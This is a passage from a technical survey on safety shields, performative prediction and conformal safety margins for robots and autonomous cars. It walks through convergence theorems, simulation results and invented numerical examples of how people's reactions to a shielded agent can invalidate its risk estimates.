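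Prediction was probably easier in this set-up than it would be with real people. The simulated human followed a known rule and the researchers drew the initial goals at random, which left little room for the hidden influences that make recordings of human drivers misleading. The rule also stayed the same in every trial, whereas someone who works next to a robot every day might learn that it gives way when she doesn't, and would then give way less often.

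### Shields that track who they are dealing with

SLIDE builds on the *belief-space safety filter*, a shield that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2023 for dealing with agents of unknown type. The filter lists the possible types, assigns each a set of possible actions, and updates the probability of each type from what it observes. It guards against every action available to any type whose probability is currently above a threshold.

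Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, tests a shield on a simulated car that meets someone crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Along one axis, a pedestrian can move at between −2 and 2 metres per second, and a Segway rider at between −8 and 0. While both types have a probability of at least 0.2, the shield has to allow for any velocity from −8 to 2. Once the Segway rider's probability drops below 0.2, the range shrinks to −2 to 2, and the car can drive much more freely.

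Hu let the car face an opponent trained to cause accidents. The opponent learned to deceive the shield. It moved in ways that both types might move, which kept the car's probabilities close to even, so the car couldn't tell in time what it was facing. The results of 1,000 trials against such an opponent were:

| Shield | Safe trials | Completed trials |
|---|---|---|
| Considers positions and movements only | 77.7% | 37.6% |
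| Also tracks its belief about the other agent | 94.3% | 99.8% |

The first shield guards against any action by others at any time, so in theory it should be the safer of the two. It may have fallen short because, from many positions, no action is safe against everything a pedestrian or Segway rider might do. Trials also counted as unsafe if the car left the road, which may happen more often when it tries to avoid every possible movement. Both shields are also neural networks that only approximate the solution. The comparison shows that a neural worst-case shield can be both slow and unsafe, but it isn't evidence against worst-case shields that engineers can compute exactly. Exact grid methods become impractical above about seven dimensions, and this problem has 18.

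The belief-tracking shield is provably safe if its value function is exact and the other agent's action always lies within the range that the shield currently allows for. Hu calls the second condition the inference hypothesis. It fails if the shield rules out a type of agent too early or updates its probabilities too slowly. A deceptive opponent has a reason to cause this failure, and could do so by behaving like a pedestrian until the shield has ruled out a Segway.

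Hu's new verification method doesn't assume either condition. It runs the shield in many simulated encounters, counts the failures and calculates a bound on the failure rate. With $N$ runs and $k$ failures, the true failure rate is at most $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$, if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\,\epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true rate were $\epsilon$. When this probability is tiny, the true rate is almost certainly lower than $\epsilon$. Hu's shield failed in 438 of 20,000 runs. With a $\beta$ of 0.00001, this certifies that at least 97.34% of encounters are safe.

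Most of those failures followed from a wrong belief. The inference hypothesis failed in 475 runs, and 338 of these ended in a safety violation. The other 19,525 runs had 100 violations, a rate of about 0.5%. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, from the start of an encounter, whether the shield's beliefs will be reliable. It rejects about 4.7% of starting states. In 20,000 new runs from accepted states, the shield failed 107 times, which raises the certified figure to 99.21%. Requiring a larger safety margin everywhere instead certified 98.7% and made the shield turn down far more encounters. In the rejected states, the car hands control to a human driver or switches to a more cautious shield. The 99.21% does not cover those states, so the safety of the whole system also depends on that backup.

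Hu states that the certificate holds only for the fixed opponent policy used in the simulation. He expects less aggressive opponents to cause no more failures, which is plausible but not part of the proof. The calculation also assumes that the shield's interventions do not change the distribution of encounters, and Hu acknowledges that this may fail when the car's actions strongly influence the other agent. The simulated opponent reacted to the shielded car by a fixed rule, so the failure count includes those reactions but not the effects of pedestrians changing how they react after months of meeting such cars. To certify the shield for those pedestrians, an engineer would need to simulate their changed behavior, and do so again each time a new version of the shield changed it further.

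## What happens when a model is retrained on reactions it has caused?

When drivers or pedestrians react to a shield, refitting its risk model on new data may not be enough. The new model may change what the shield blocks, and people may react to that change too, which would make the new data out of date. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges.

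A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* $D(\theta)$ gives the distribution of the data that appear after someone deploys the model $\theta$. Ordinary machine learning assumes that $D$ is the same for every $\theta$. In practice the deployer doesn't know the map and sees data only from the models it has deployed.

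Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call a change in the data *endogenous* if the deployed model caused it and *exogenous* if it would have happened anyway, such as a rise in the average age of a hospital's patients. Retraining can catch up with a single exogenous change, but if the change was endogenous, deploying the retrained model may cause another change.

### When does retraining settle?

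Suppose a model is a single number $\theta$, its prediction of an average outcome, and the true average after deployment is $1 + a\theta$. Retraining sets the next prediction to the average that the last one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = 1 + a\,\theta_t.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and a first prediction of 0, the next predictions are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and they approach 2, where prediction and outcome agree. With $a = -1.5$, they are 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63 and 3.44, and the swings keep growing. A prediction of 0.4 would be correct here, since $1 - 1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$, but retraining moves away from it. Each round multiplies the difference from the correct prediction by $a$, so retraining converges only if $a$ is between −1 and 1.

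The sign of $a$ also matters, and Fybish and Susnjak give a medical example of each. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts death, the prediction is self-fulfilling and $a$ is positive. If a hospital gives extra care to patients whom a model expects to be readmitted, the prediction is self-negating and $a$ is negative. Smaller corrections can stop self-negating swings. With $a = -1.5$, a company that moved its prediction only 40% of the way to the new average would reach 0.4 in one round. With $a = 1.5$, the correct prediction is −2, and any correction from 0, however small, moves the prediction further from it.

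Perdomo and colleagues prove a general result for models with many parameters. They measure how strongly the data react by the *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$, the smallest number for which

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$$

holds for every pair of models. Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem also restricts the loss function, which scores the model's errors. The loss must be *strongly convex*, so that it curves upwards by at least some constant $\gamma$ everywhere. It must also be *smooth*, so that its slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. If

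$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. In the one-number case with loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta)^2$, both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the size of $a$, which gives the same limit as before.

The proof compares two deployed models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that retraining on $D(\theta)$ produces. On the data $D(\theta')$, the average loss is lowest at $G(\theta')$, so its slope there is zero (leaving aside models at the edge of the permitted range). Switching to the data $D(\theta)$ changes the slope at that point by at most $\beta$ times the distance between the two distributions, and so by at most $\beta\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$. Strong convexity means that the slope is at least $\gamma$ times the distance to the new lowest point, $G(\theta)$. Therefore

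$$\lVert G(\theta) - G(\theta')\rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

If the factor $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining then leaves exactly one model unchanged, and repeated retraining converges to it.

Convergence may still be slow. With a factor of 0.9, it takes 22 rounds of retraining to cut the distance to a tenth. If drivers need six months to get used to each version of a car, those rounds take 11 years.

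If any one of the conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. In one counterexample, the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, so the best model is always at one end of the permitted range, and retraining jumps between the two ends however little the model changes the data. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants adjusted a little and failed to converge when they adjusted a lot. It also converged at some settings that the theorem doesn't cover. The simulated applicants followed a smooth formula, so the test provides little evidence about people who react abruptly.

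### Stable models and optimal models

A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining would return the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model's deployment would produce. Only the second definition accounts for how changing the model would change the data.

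Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. The model predicts $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and its loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

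Suppose $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and $X = +1$. The stable model predicts heads with 75% probability, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. Its average loss is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because its more extreme prediction makes the coin less random and so easier to predict.

A shield needs correct risk estimates, so the stable model is the better choice of the two. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the sensitivity is low and the loss is well behaved. This doesn't help a company with a shield much, because "optimal" here means having the best prediction score, which doesn't take into account how many people crash or whether the cars get anywhere.

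### Retraining a shield

For a shield, the deployed model is the risk estimate, the data are the other agents' responses while the shield is active, and retraining means estimating the risk again. If the estimate is a single number, dividing crashes by attempts gives the average that minimises squared error, so this case fits the retraining setup well up to this point.

The theorem stops applying at the shield's limit. Other drivers see only what the cars do, not the estimate. If the limit is 0.05, the cars behave the same way at estimates of 0.01 and 0.049, but in opposite ways at 0.049 and 0.051. A tiny change in the estimate can therefore cause a large change in the data, so no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds the data's sensitivity to the estimate. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with the same kind of jump, in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0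 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no prediction is stable.

In an invented traffic version, cars want to merge in front of other drivers. The more often they merge, the more drivers close the gap to keep them out, so if the cars merge in a share $q$ of their opportunities, each merge has a crash risk of $0.02 + 0.08q$. A few test cars measure this risk every round, even during a ban.

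The table follows two shields that both start from an estimate of 0.02. One bans merging whenever the estimate is above 0.05. The other, like the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, limits how often the cars merge so that the estimated crash risk per opportunity, $q$ times the risk of merging, is at most 0.05.

| Round | Ban: share of merges | Ban: crash risk per opportunity | Limited frequency: share of merges | Limited frequency: crash risk per opportunity |
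|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.100 | 100% | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.000 | 50% | 0.030 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.100 | 83% | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.000 | 58% | 0.038 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.100 | 76% | 0.061 |
| Long run | Alternates | Alternates | 68% | 0.050 |

The shield with a ban never settles, and in every other round the risk is twice the limit. The second shield settles exactly at the limit, but its risk exceeds the limit in rounds 1, 3 and 5. A convergence theorem describes where retraining ends, but every round before that deploys the shield among real people. The theorem doesn't cover the second shield, because near an estimate of 0.05 the true risk moves 1.6 times as much as the estimate. Retraining still converges because that factor is only 0.73 at the stable point.

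If drivers instead get used to merging cars, so that the risk falls as the cars merge more often, a shield with a ban can have two stable outcomes. A company that starts with a high estimate of the risk stays frozen, like the one at the junction, while a company that starts with a low estimate keeps merging safely. The cautious company would never discover the better outcome through further retraining.

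*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains why it is hard to detect that a stable model is not optimal. A company can check that a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produced, but to check that the model is optimal, the company has to know what data every other model would have produced.

### Drivers with memories

Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying a given model always produces the same distribution of data. Drivers who remember earlier cars break this assumption. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension by Brown and colleagues in which the next distribution depends on both the model and the previous distribution. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) also uses this extension. In the simplest form of the extension, a fixed share of people adjust in each round and the rest do not change. Retraining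 still converges under conditions like those of the original theorem.

Slow reactions can make an unsafe shield look safe at first. In the original merging example, suppose the cars start merging at every opportunity and 30% of the drivers who have not yet adjusted do so each month. The measured risk is 0.044 after one month, which is within the limit, and 0.061 after two. A company that re-estimates the risk after a month would keep the shield, although the risk is rising toward 0.10.

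On the other hand, slow reactions can prevent swings because they have the same effect as smaller corrections. In the one-number case with $a = -1.5$, the growing swings disappear if 40% of people adjust in each round. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* combines the two considerations in an algorithm that deploys the same policy several times before retraining.

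### Policies instead of predictions

A shielded agent follows a policy instead of only making predictions, and the policy affects which situations it meets. Mandal and colleagues therefore define stability and optimality for policies. A policy is stable if it earns the most reward possible in the environment it produces. It is optimal if no other policy would earn more in the environment that the other policy would produce.

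They show the gap in an environment with one state and two actions, A and B. If a policy takes A with probability $\theta$, the reward is $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ for A and $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$ for B. Always taking B is stable and gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Taking A a quarter of the time gives $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/8$, or 0.525 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Retraining would move the model away from this better policy, just as the learner in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem drifts towards the policy with the lower reward.

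In ordinary reinforcement learning, total reward is a linear function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. The counterexample in which retraining jumped between extremes also had a linear objective. Mandal and colleagues make the objective curved by subtracting $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared frequencies, a penalty that favours policies that spread their time evenly. If $\lambda$ is large enough, retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective.

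The theorem can require an enormous $\lambda$. Take ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, so each step counts 10% less than the one before. If the transitions have a sensitivity of only 0.01 and the rewards do not react at all, $\lambda$ must be above roughly 1.9 million. With rewards of at most 1 per step, an agent can collect no more than 10 in total, while even the most evenly spread policy incurs a penalty of more than 4 million, so rewards would have almost no effect on the policy. The condition is sufficient and may be far stricter than necessary, but the theorem guarantees little for a useful agent. The penalty also favors spreading the policy evenly over all actions, whereas a shield is meant to block some of them, so a designer would have to exclude the dangerous actions before applying the penalty.

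The same paper's experiments use a small grid world with two agents, where the second responds to the first according to a smooth formula. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result to environments too large to treat state by state, and bounds the distance between stable and optimal policies. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, all earlier work in this area aimed for stable policies, which can be worse than the optimal one.

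### Several companies on the same road

Other companies may retrain their models on the same drivers at the same time. In the one-number case, suppose that $n$ companies predict the same average, and each company's prediction moves that average with $a = -0.3$. If they start from the same prediction and retrain together, each round multiplies the difference from the correct prediction by $-0.3n$. One company converges quickly (a factor of −0.3), three converge slowly (−0.9), and with four the swings grow (−1.2). None of the four could discover the problem by testing its own influence, which is still −0.3.

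Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study forecasters who influence the outcome they predict, such as hedge funds that forecast the same price and move it by trading. Each forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, in proportion to the forecaster's influence. In every round, the forecasters adjust their models to reduce their errors, and a learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Piliouras and Yu prove that with small enough learning rates, the forecasters converge to a stable point that is also optimal. But for any fixed learning rate that they share, their behaviour can become chaotic if their combined influence $L$ is large enough. Chaos here means that, for many pairs of starting points, the two sequences of forecasts repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again.

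In their simulation, a single weight $p$ between 0 and 1 describes all the models, and its stable value is 0.7. Each round changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{20\eta(1+L)(p-0.7)}}.$$

With $\eta = 0.05$, $L = 14$ and a first value of 0.2, the formula gives 1.00, 0.84, 0.39 and 0.98, and never settles. The formula's slope at the stable value, 0.7, shows that this value stops attracting nearby ones when $L$ exceeds about 8.5. If each forecaster had an influence of 1, the values could settle with at most eight forecasters. Reducing the learning rate would raise this limit, but adding enough forecasters would still exceed it.

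The forecasters in this model share a learning rate, and outcomes respond to them linearly. Real companies would retrain at different times and on different data, so the exact threshold doesn't apply to traffic. The conclusion that individually harmless influences can together cause instability depends much less on these details.

Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, look for a condition that companies could check. The usual smoothness constant $\beta$ is hard to verify without knowing how far the data can shift. They instead measure how much the slope of each player's loss changes when everybody's decisions change. If $\hat\varepsilon_i$ is this sensitivity for player $i$ and $\alpha$ measures the curvature of the whole game, retraining converges if

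$$\alpha > \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \hat\varepsilon_i^2}.$$

For the four companies above, $\alpha$ is 1 and each $\hat\varepsilon_i$ is 0.6, so the right side is 1.2 and the condition fails, as it should. Their algorithm estimates the sensitivities during retraining and adds curvature to the players' losses until the condition holds. But the estimates come only from decisions the players have already tried. If no shield has yet crossed its limit and banned a manoeuvre, the data don't show the jump that a ban would cause.

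### Beyond the convergence limit

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that no efficient method is likely to find a stable model in general when the reactions are strong. Let $\rho = \varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, the factor from the convergence proof. Retraining works when $\rho$ is below 1. Once $\rho$ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. This holds even for a squared loss and data that shift linearly. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of retraining rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters, however the models to try are chosen.

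These results concern the hardest cases with many parameters. If reactions have no jumps, a company with one uncertain number could try several values and see which turns out to be correct. A shield that estimates a separate risk for every action in every state has many parameters, but nobody has shown that traffic resembles the hard cases. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that adding curvature to the loss until $\rho$ falls below 1 may remove the stable models that were worth finding.

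Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a different approach, in which the company deliberately deploys a range of models, fits a formula for the distribution map to the results, and looks for the best model under that formula. A cautious version assumes that the true map is the worst one within some distance of the fitted formula, much as a robust shield does with transition probabilities. For a shield, this would mean putting several versions on real roads and leaving each in place until drivers had adjusted. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a distribution map from real deployments in this way. Most experiments start from a fixed dataset and use a formula to add reactions, so there is no measured value of $\varepsilon$ for drivers or pedestrians to compare with $\gamma/\beta$.

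## Can a safety margin stay valid when behaviour changes with it?

Many planners forecast where each other agent will be and keep a certain distance from that position, plus a safety margin for forecast errors, without calculating the risk of an action. An engineer can set the margin from past errors using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that makes no assumptions about how the forecaster works. But the margin changes where the ego agent goes, and the other agents may respond in ways that change the errors. This is the retraining problem again, except that the deployed model is a distance or a short list of distances.

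### From past errors to a safety distance

Suppose an engineer has records of 19 encounters between a robot and pedestrians. For each encounter, she notes the largest distance between a forecast position and the true one. She wants a margin that the largest error in a new encounter will exceed at most 10% of the time. Conformal prediction sorts the $K$ recorded errors from the smallest, $U_{(1)}$, to the largest, $U_{(K)}$. For an accepted failure probability $\alpha$, the margin is

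$$q = U_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (K+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the margin is the 18th smallest error. If the three largest errors are 0.6, 0.7 and 1.6 metres, the margin is 0.7 metres.

The proof is a counting argument. If the new encounter is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20. A poor forecaster makes the margin wider but does not lower this probability. With fewer than nine encounters, the formula requires an error beyond the largest on record, so the margin is infinite.

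The 90% is an average over all the sets of records she might have collected, and her 19 pedestrians may have been unusually predictable. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a version of the guarantee that holds for a single dataset. With 250 errors and $\alpha = 0.15$, it gives 99% confidence that at least about 80% of new errors will be within the margin.

The counting argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the old errors and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this. But suppose the robot had no margin when the engineer made her records. Once she turns on the 0.7-metre margin, the robot gives people more room, and they sidestep and hesitate less. The new errors come from a different distribution, so the 20 places are no longer equally likely. If she makes new records and calculates a new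 margin, the robot's path changes again. This kind of distribution shift is endogenous, because the ego agent's change of policy causes it.

### Recalibrating in rounds

Binny and Dixit repeat the calibration until the margin stops changing. The ego agent starts with no margin. In each round, they record encounters and calculate the margin $\hat q$ that the new errors require, with a separate value for each of the ten steps that the forecaster looks ahead. They then move most of the way from the old margin to the new one:

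$$q_{j+1} = (1-\gamma)\,q_j + \gamma\,\hat q_{j+1},$$

with $\gamma$ at 0.8 or 0.9. They stop when the change falls below a threshold.

Their convergence proof has two constants. $L_{MPC}$ limits how much the distribution of the agents' paths can change per unit of change in the margin, and $L_{CP}$ limits how much the required margin can change per unit of change in that distribution. If

$$L_{MPC} \cdot L_{CP} < 1,$$

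the rounds converge to a single stable margin, by the same fixed-point theorem that Perdomo and colleagues use for performative stability. At that margin, new encounters come from the same distribution as the calibration records, so exchangeability holds and the guarantee is valid again.

Binny and Dixit argue that $L_{CP}$ is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but this bound can fail. Suppose 89.5% of errors are 0.2 metres and 10.5% are 3 metres, so a margin that covers 90% of errors has to be 3 metres. If one percentage point of errors shifts from 3 metres to 0.2 metres, the margin drops to 0.2 metres. The earth mover's distance between the two distributions is 0.028 metres, so the margin changes by 100 times that distance. Errors like these are plausible for a pedestrian who usually waits but sometimes crosses.

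Binny and Dixit tested the method with simulated cars that had to cross a circle, ten car lengths wide for two cars and fifteen for three. Only the ego agent had a margin in the two-car test, while every car had one in the three-car test. The one-off method calibrated on 1,000 encounters, and the iterative methods used 250 in each of four rounds. One iterative method changed only the margin, while the other also retrained the forecaster. A run succeeded if the ego agent reached its goal within 30 seconds and nobody collided. The middle column for each test gives the share of cases in which a car's true position was outside its predicted region. The targets were at most 15% with two cars and 10% with three.

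| Method | Two cars: collisions | Outside region | Success | Three cars: collisions | Outside region | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| One-off calibration | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Iterated margin | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Iterated margin and forecaster | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

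One-off calibration was too cautious with two cars and too optimistic with three. With two cars, the likely reason is that the calibration records came from a car with no margin, which often got into conflicts that were hard to forecast. Once the car kept its distance, the other car became more predictable, so the margin was much wider than necessary and in some runs led to a deadlock. With three cars, all of them changed their driving at once, which probably produced paths unlike those the forecaster had learned from.

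Each method had 200 test runs. With two cars, one-off calibration failed in 19 runs, compared with 7 and 6 for the iterative methods. With three cars, iterating the margin alone brought the share outside the region close to the target but did not improve the success rate. Retraining the forecaster as well did improve it.

The early rounds can be dangerous. In the two-car test, no runs ended in a collision in round 1, when the iterated margin was very wide. In round 2 the margin had shrunk too far, and 6.5% of runs ended in a collision. By round 4 the collision rate had fallen to 0.5%. The guarantee applies only to the stable margin.

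With three cars, the loop for the margin alone met its stopping rule after four rounds. When Binny and Dixit kept it running, the margins started to change again, so a small change in the last round does not show that the loop has converged. The margins swung more when each round moved them further towards the new value. Binny and Dixit concluded that the loop's fixed point is unstable. Their theorem rules this out, so at least one of its conditions probably fails in this test.

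### Enlarging each margin in advance

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025; published in conference proceedings in 2026) offers a guarantee for every round. The method starts with a margin that is certainly wide enough. Whenever the margin changes, the method adds an allowance for how far that change could alter the other agents' behaviour.

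Let $r_j$ be the margin in round $j$, and $q_j$ the margin that the errors recorded in that round require. A new margin $r_{j+1}$ makes the planner choose different controls, such as speeds. Suppose the controls change by at most $L_U$ for each metre of change in the margin, and the other agents' positions change by at most $\beta$ metres for each unit of change in the controls. Their positions then change by at most $\kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|$, where $\kappa = \beta L_U$ is called the gain. The forecast stays the same, so the forecast error can't grow by more than this either. The new margin is wide enough if

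$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|.$$

The unknown $r_{j+1}$ is on both sides. If the margin is shrinking, the absolute value is $r_j - r_{j+1}$, and collecting terms gives $(1+\kappa)\,r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa r_j$. The other case works the same way. For $\kappa < 1$, the smallest safe margin is

$$r_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j \le r_j, \\[2ex] \dfrac{q_j - \kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j > r_j. \end{cases}$$

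When the margin is too wide, the rule takes a weighted average of the old margin and the required one, so the margin shrinks only part of the way. When the margin is too narrow, the rule increases it beyond the required value. For example, with $\kappa = 0.25$, an old margin of 0.6 metres and a required margin of 0.8 metres, the new margin is 0.87 metres.

In an invented example, people swerve more when the robot comes closer, so a robot using a margin of $r$ metres needs one of $0.92 - 0.15r$ metres. The engineer doesn't know this formula but assumes a conservative gain of 0.25. The table compares her rule with plain recalibration, which adopts whatever margin the last round required. Both start with a margin of 2 metres.

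| Round | Plain recalibration: margin | Margin required | Enlarged: margin | Margin required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.62 | 2.00 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

In round 1, plain recalibration sets the margin 21 centimetres too narrow because its data come from people who had plenty of room. Both rules end up at 0.80 metres, but the rule that enlarges the margin never sets it too narrow on the way.

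Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated car that meets a pedestrian. The pedestrian walks in a straight line but moves away from the car as it approaches, a reaction they deliberately left out of the forecaster. The car had to stay at least 0.8 from the pedestrian, plus the margin. Under the new rule, the margin settled at about 0.78, and the pedestrian stayed within that distance of the forecast position in 90% of runs, which was the intended coverage. Two methods that calibrated only once used a margin of about 0.54 and lost almost all their coverage. Coverage under plain recalibration also fell to nearly zero in the early rounds, then recovered. The car's path scored better on performance with the narrower margins, so an operator who looked only at performance would have preferred them.

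### Coverage and collisions

*Coverage* is the probability that the other agents stay within the margin around their forecast positions. Losing coverage doesn't necessarily lead to collisions. With one-off calibration and three cars, 40.4% of positions were outside the predicted region, but the collision rate was 2.3%.

The margin treats errors in every direction alike, so a pedestrian who was forecast to step forward but steps back leaves the predicted region without being in any danger. In the car-and-pedestrian test, the pedestrian's reaction always pushes her directly away from the car, so the errors it causes probably add distance between them in most cases. The lost coverage shows that the stated guarantee is false for the fixed margins, but not that those cars hit people.

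Replanning can also reduce collisions when safety margins are out of date. *When Environments Shift*, by Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), deals with changes that the ego agent doesn't cause, such as denser traffic. In their simulations, a planner that stuck to its initial plan often had collisions when its margins were out of date. A planner that replanned at every step had fewer collisions, even when coverage got worse. They leave shifts caused by reactions to the ego agent for future work.

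High coverage doesn't rule out collisions either. The guarantees assume that the planner can always find a path outside all the margins. When several wide margins overlap, there may be no such path, and the ego agent has to do something that the guarantees don't cover.

### When does the enlarged margin keep its guarantee?

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margin converges if the gain $\kappa$ is below 1/3. Their proof bounds the distance from the stable margin after each round by $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ times the distance before it, plus calibration error, and this factor is below 1 only if $\kappa < 1/3$. Their second test, with simulated quadcopters, used a gain of 0.6, which makes the factor 3.

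The condition is stricter than necessary, because with perfect calibration the update rule converges for any gain below 1. If the margin is below the stable value, the rule raises it to at least that value in one round. If the margin is above the stable value, it stays above, and its distance from that value is multiplied by at most $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ each round, which is 0.75 for a gain of 0.6. The safety guarantee in each round doesn't depend on convergence, but it does require the assumed gain to be at least as large as the real one.

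The quadcopter test provides little evidence on that point. One quadcopter flew among five others, starting with a margin of 8 metres, although only an approach within about 12 centimetres counted as a collision. The margin shrank to 3.8 metres after one round and about 1 metre after five, and the quadcopter made better progress towards its goal. But all four methods, including the two with a fixed margin of 1.3 metres, avoided every collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to fly in a group where everyone avoided collisions, so changes in the margin hardly affected them. The test therefore shows that the rule can remove unnecessary caution, but not whether its allowance for reactions is large enough.

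Plain recalibration and the enlarged margin both stop changing only when the margin equals the required one. For a gain below 1, the theory allows just one such value, so both methods should settle at the same margin, yet the enlarged margin settled at a smaller one. Noise could explain this, since each round had only 200 calibration runs, or the quadcopters may have reacted more strongly than the assumed gain allows.

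The method also needs a first margin that is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any policy the ego agent might follow. This is easy in open air, but in a busy corridor an 8-metre margin would keep the robot from moving, so it could only record how people walk around a stationary robot.

The bound on other agents' sensitivity, $\beta$, is harder to obtain. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for it from limits on how strongly each agent's next position depends on the current positions and controls. Small differences can grow at every step, and the formula adds up this growth. If a difference in an agent's position can grow by 5% per step, the sum over 50 steps is about 209, and at 10% it is about 1,164. They acknowledge that the result can be far too conservative, and a gain of 1 or more makes the update rule unusable.

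Alternatively, they propose estimating the bound by trying a range of margins and taking the steepest change observed. In a simulator this takes only computing time. With real pedestrians, somebody would have to use the narrow margins to find out whether they are safe. The estimate may also miss a sudden jump between two of the margins tried.

The guarantee also depends on the amount of data. For a 90% guarantee, the basic formula would use the 901st smallest of 1,000 errors, but the method uses the 939th to allow for sampling error at 95% confidence. It can't produce a margin with fewer than 150 runs per round. The 5% chance of a misleading sample applies to every round, so over 20 rounds the theorem gives no assurance that all of them were safe unless the engineer sets a lower chance for each.

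The simulated agents in these tests react to the ego agent's position or actions by rules that don't change between rounds. But pedestrians who learn over months that a car always yields may behave differently even when its path hasn't changed. Recalibration would account for this in the next round, but the allowance for the current round would not, because it depends only on how much the margin changes.

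### Testing reactions in a simulator before moving

If the robot has a good simulator of people, it can run the rounds there before acting on a plan, so nobody encounters the unsafe early versions. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this repeatedly while the robot drives. The robot first plans a path with no margin. It then simulates how the crowd would react to that path, measures the forecaster's errors in the simulation, sets the margin and plans again. After up to ten rounds, it carries out the first part of the final plan.

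In a simulated crowd of ten, people stayed within the region predicted by the main version of this method for the whole 1.25-second forecast 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a fixed margin calibrated in advance on crowds without a robot. Both met the 75% target. The better coverage did not visibly improve safety. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 of 100 trials with the new method and 99 with the fixed margin, a difference well within chance. When the robot replanned after every step, it succeeded in 97 trials with the new method and all 100 with the fixed margin.

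The simulated people in both the robot's planner and the test followed ORCA, a standard formula by which agents share the work of avoiding each other, so the robot was predicting reactions with almost the right model. Huang and colleagues suggest that this explains why one round worked nearly as well as ten, and they expect real people to require more rounds.

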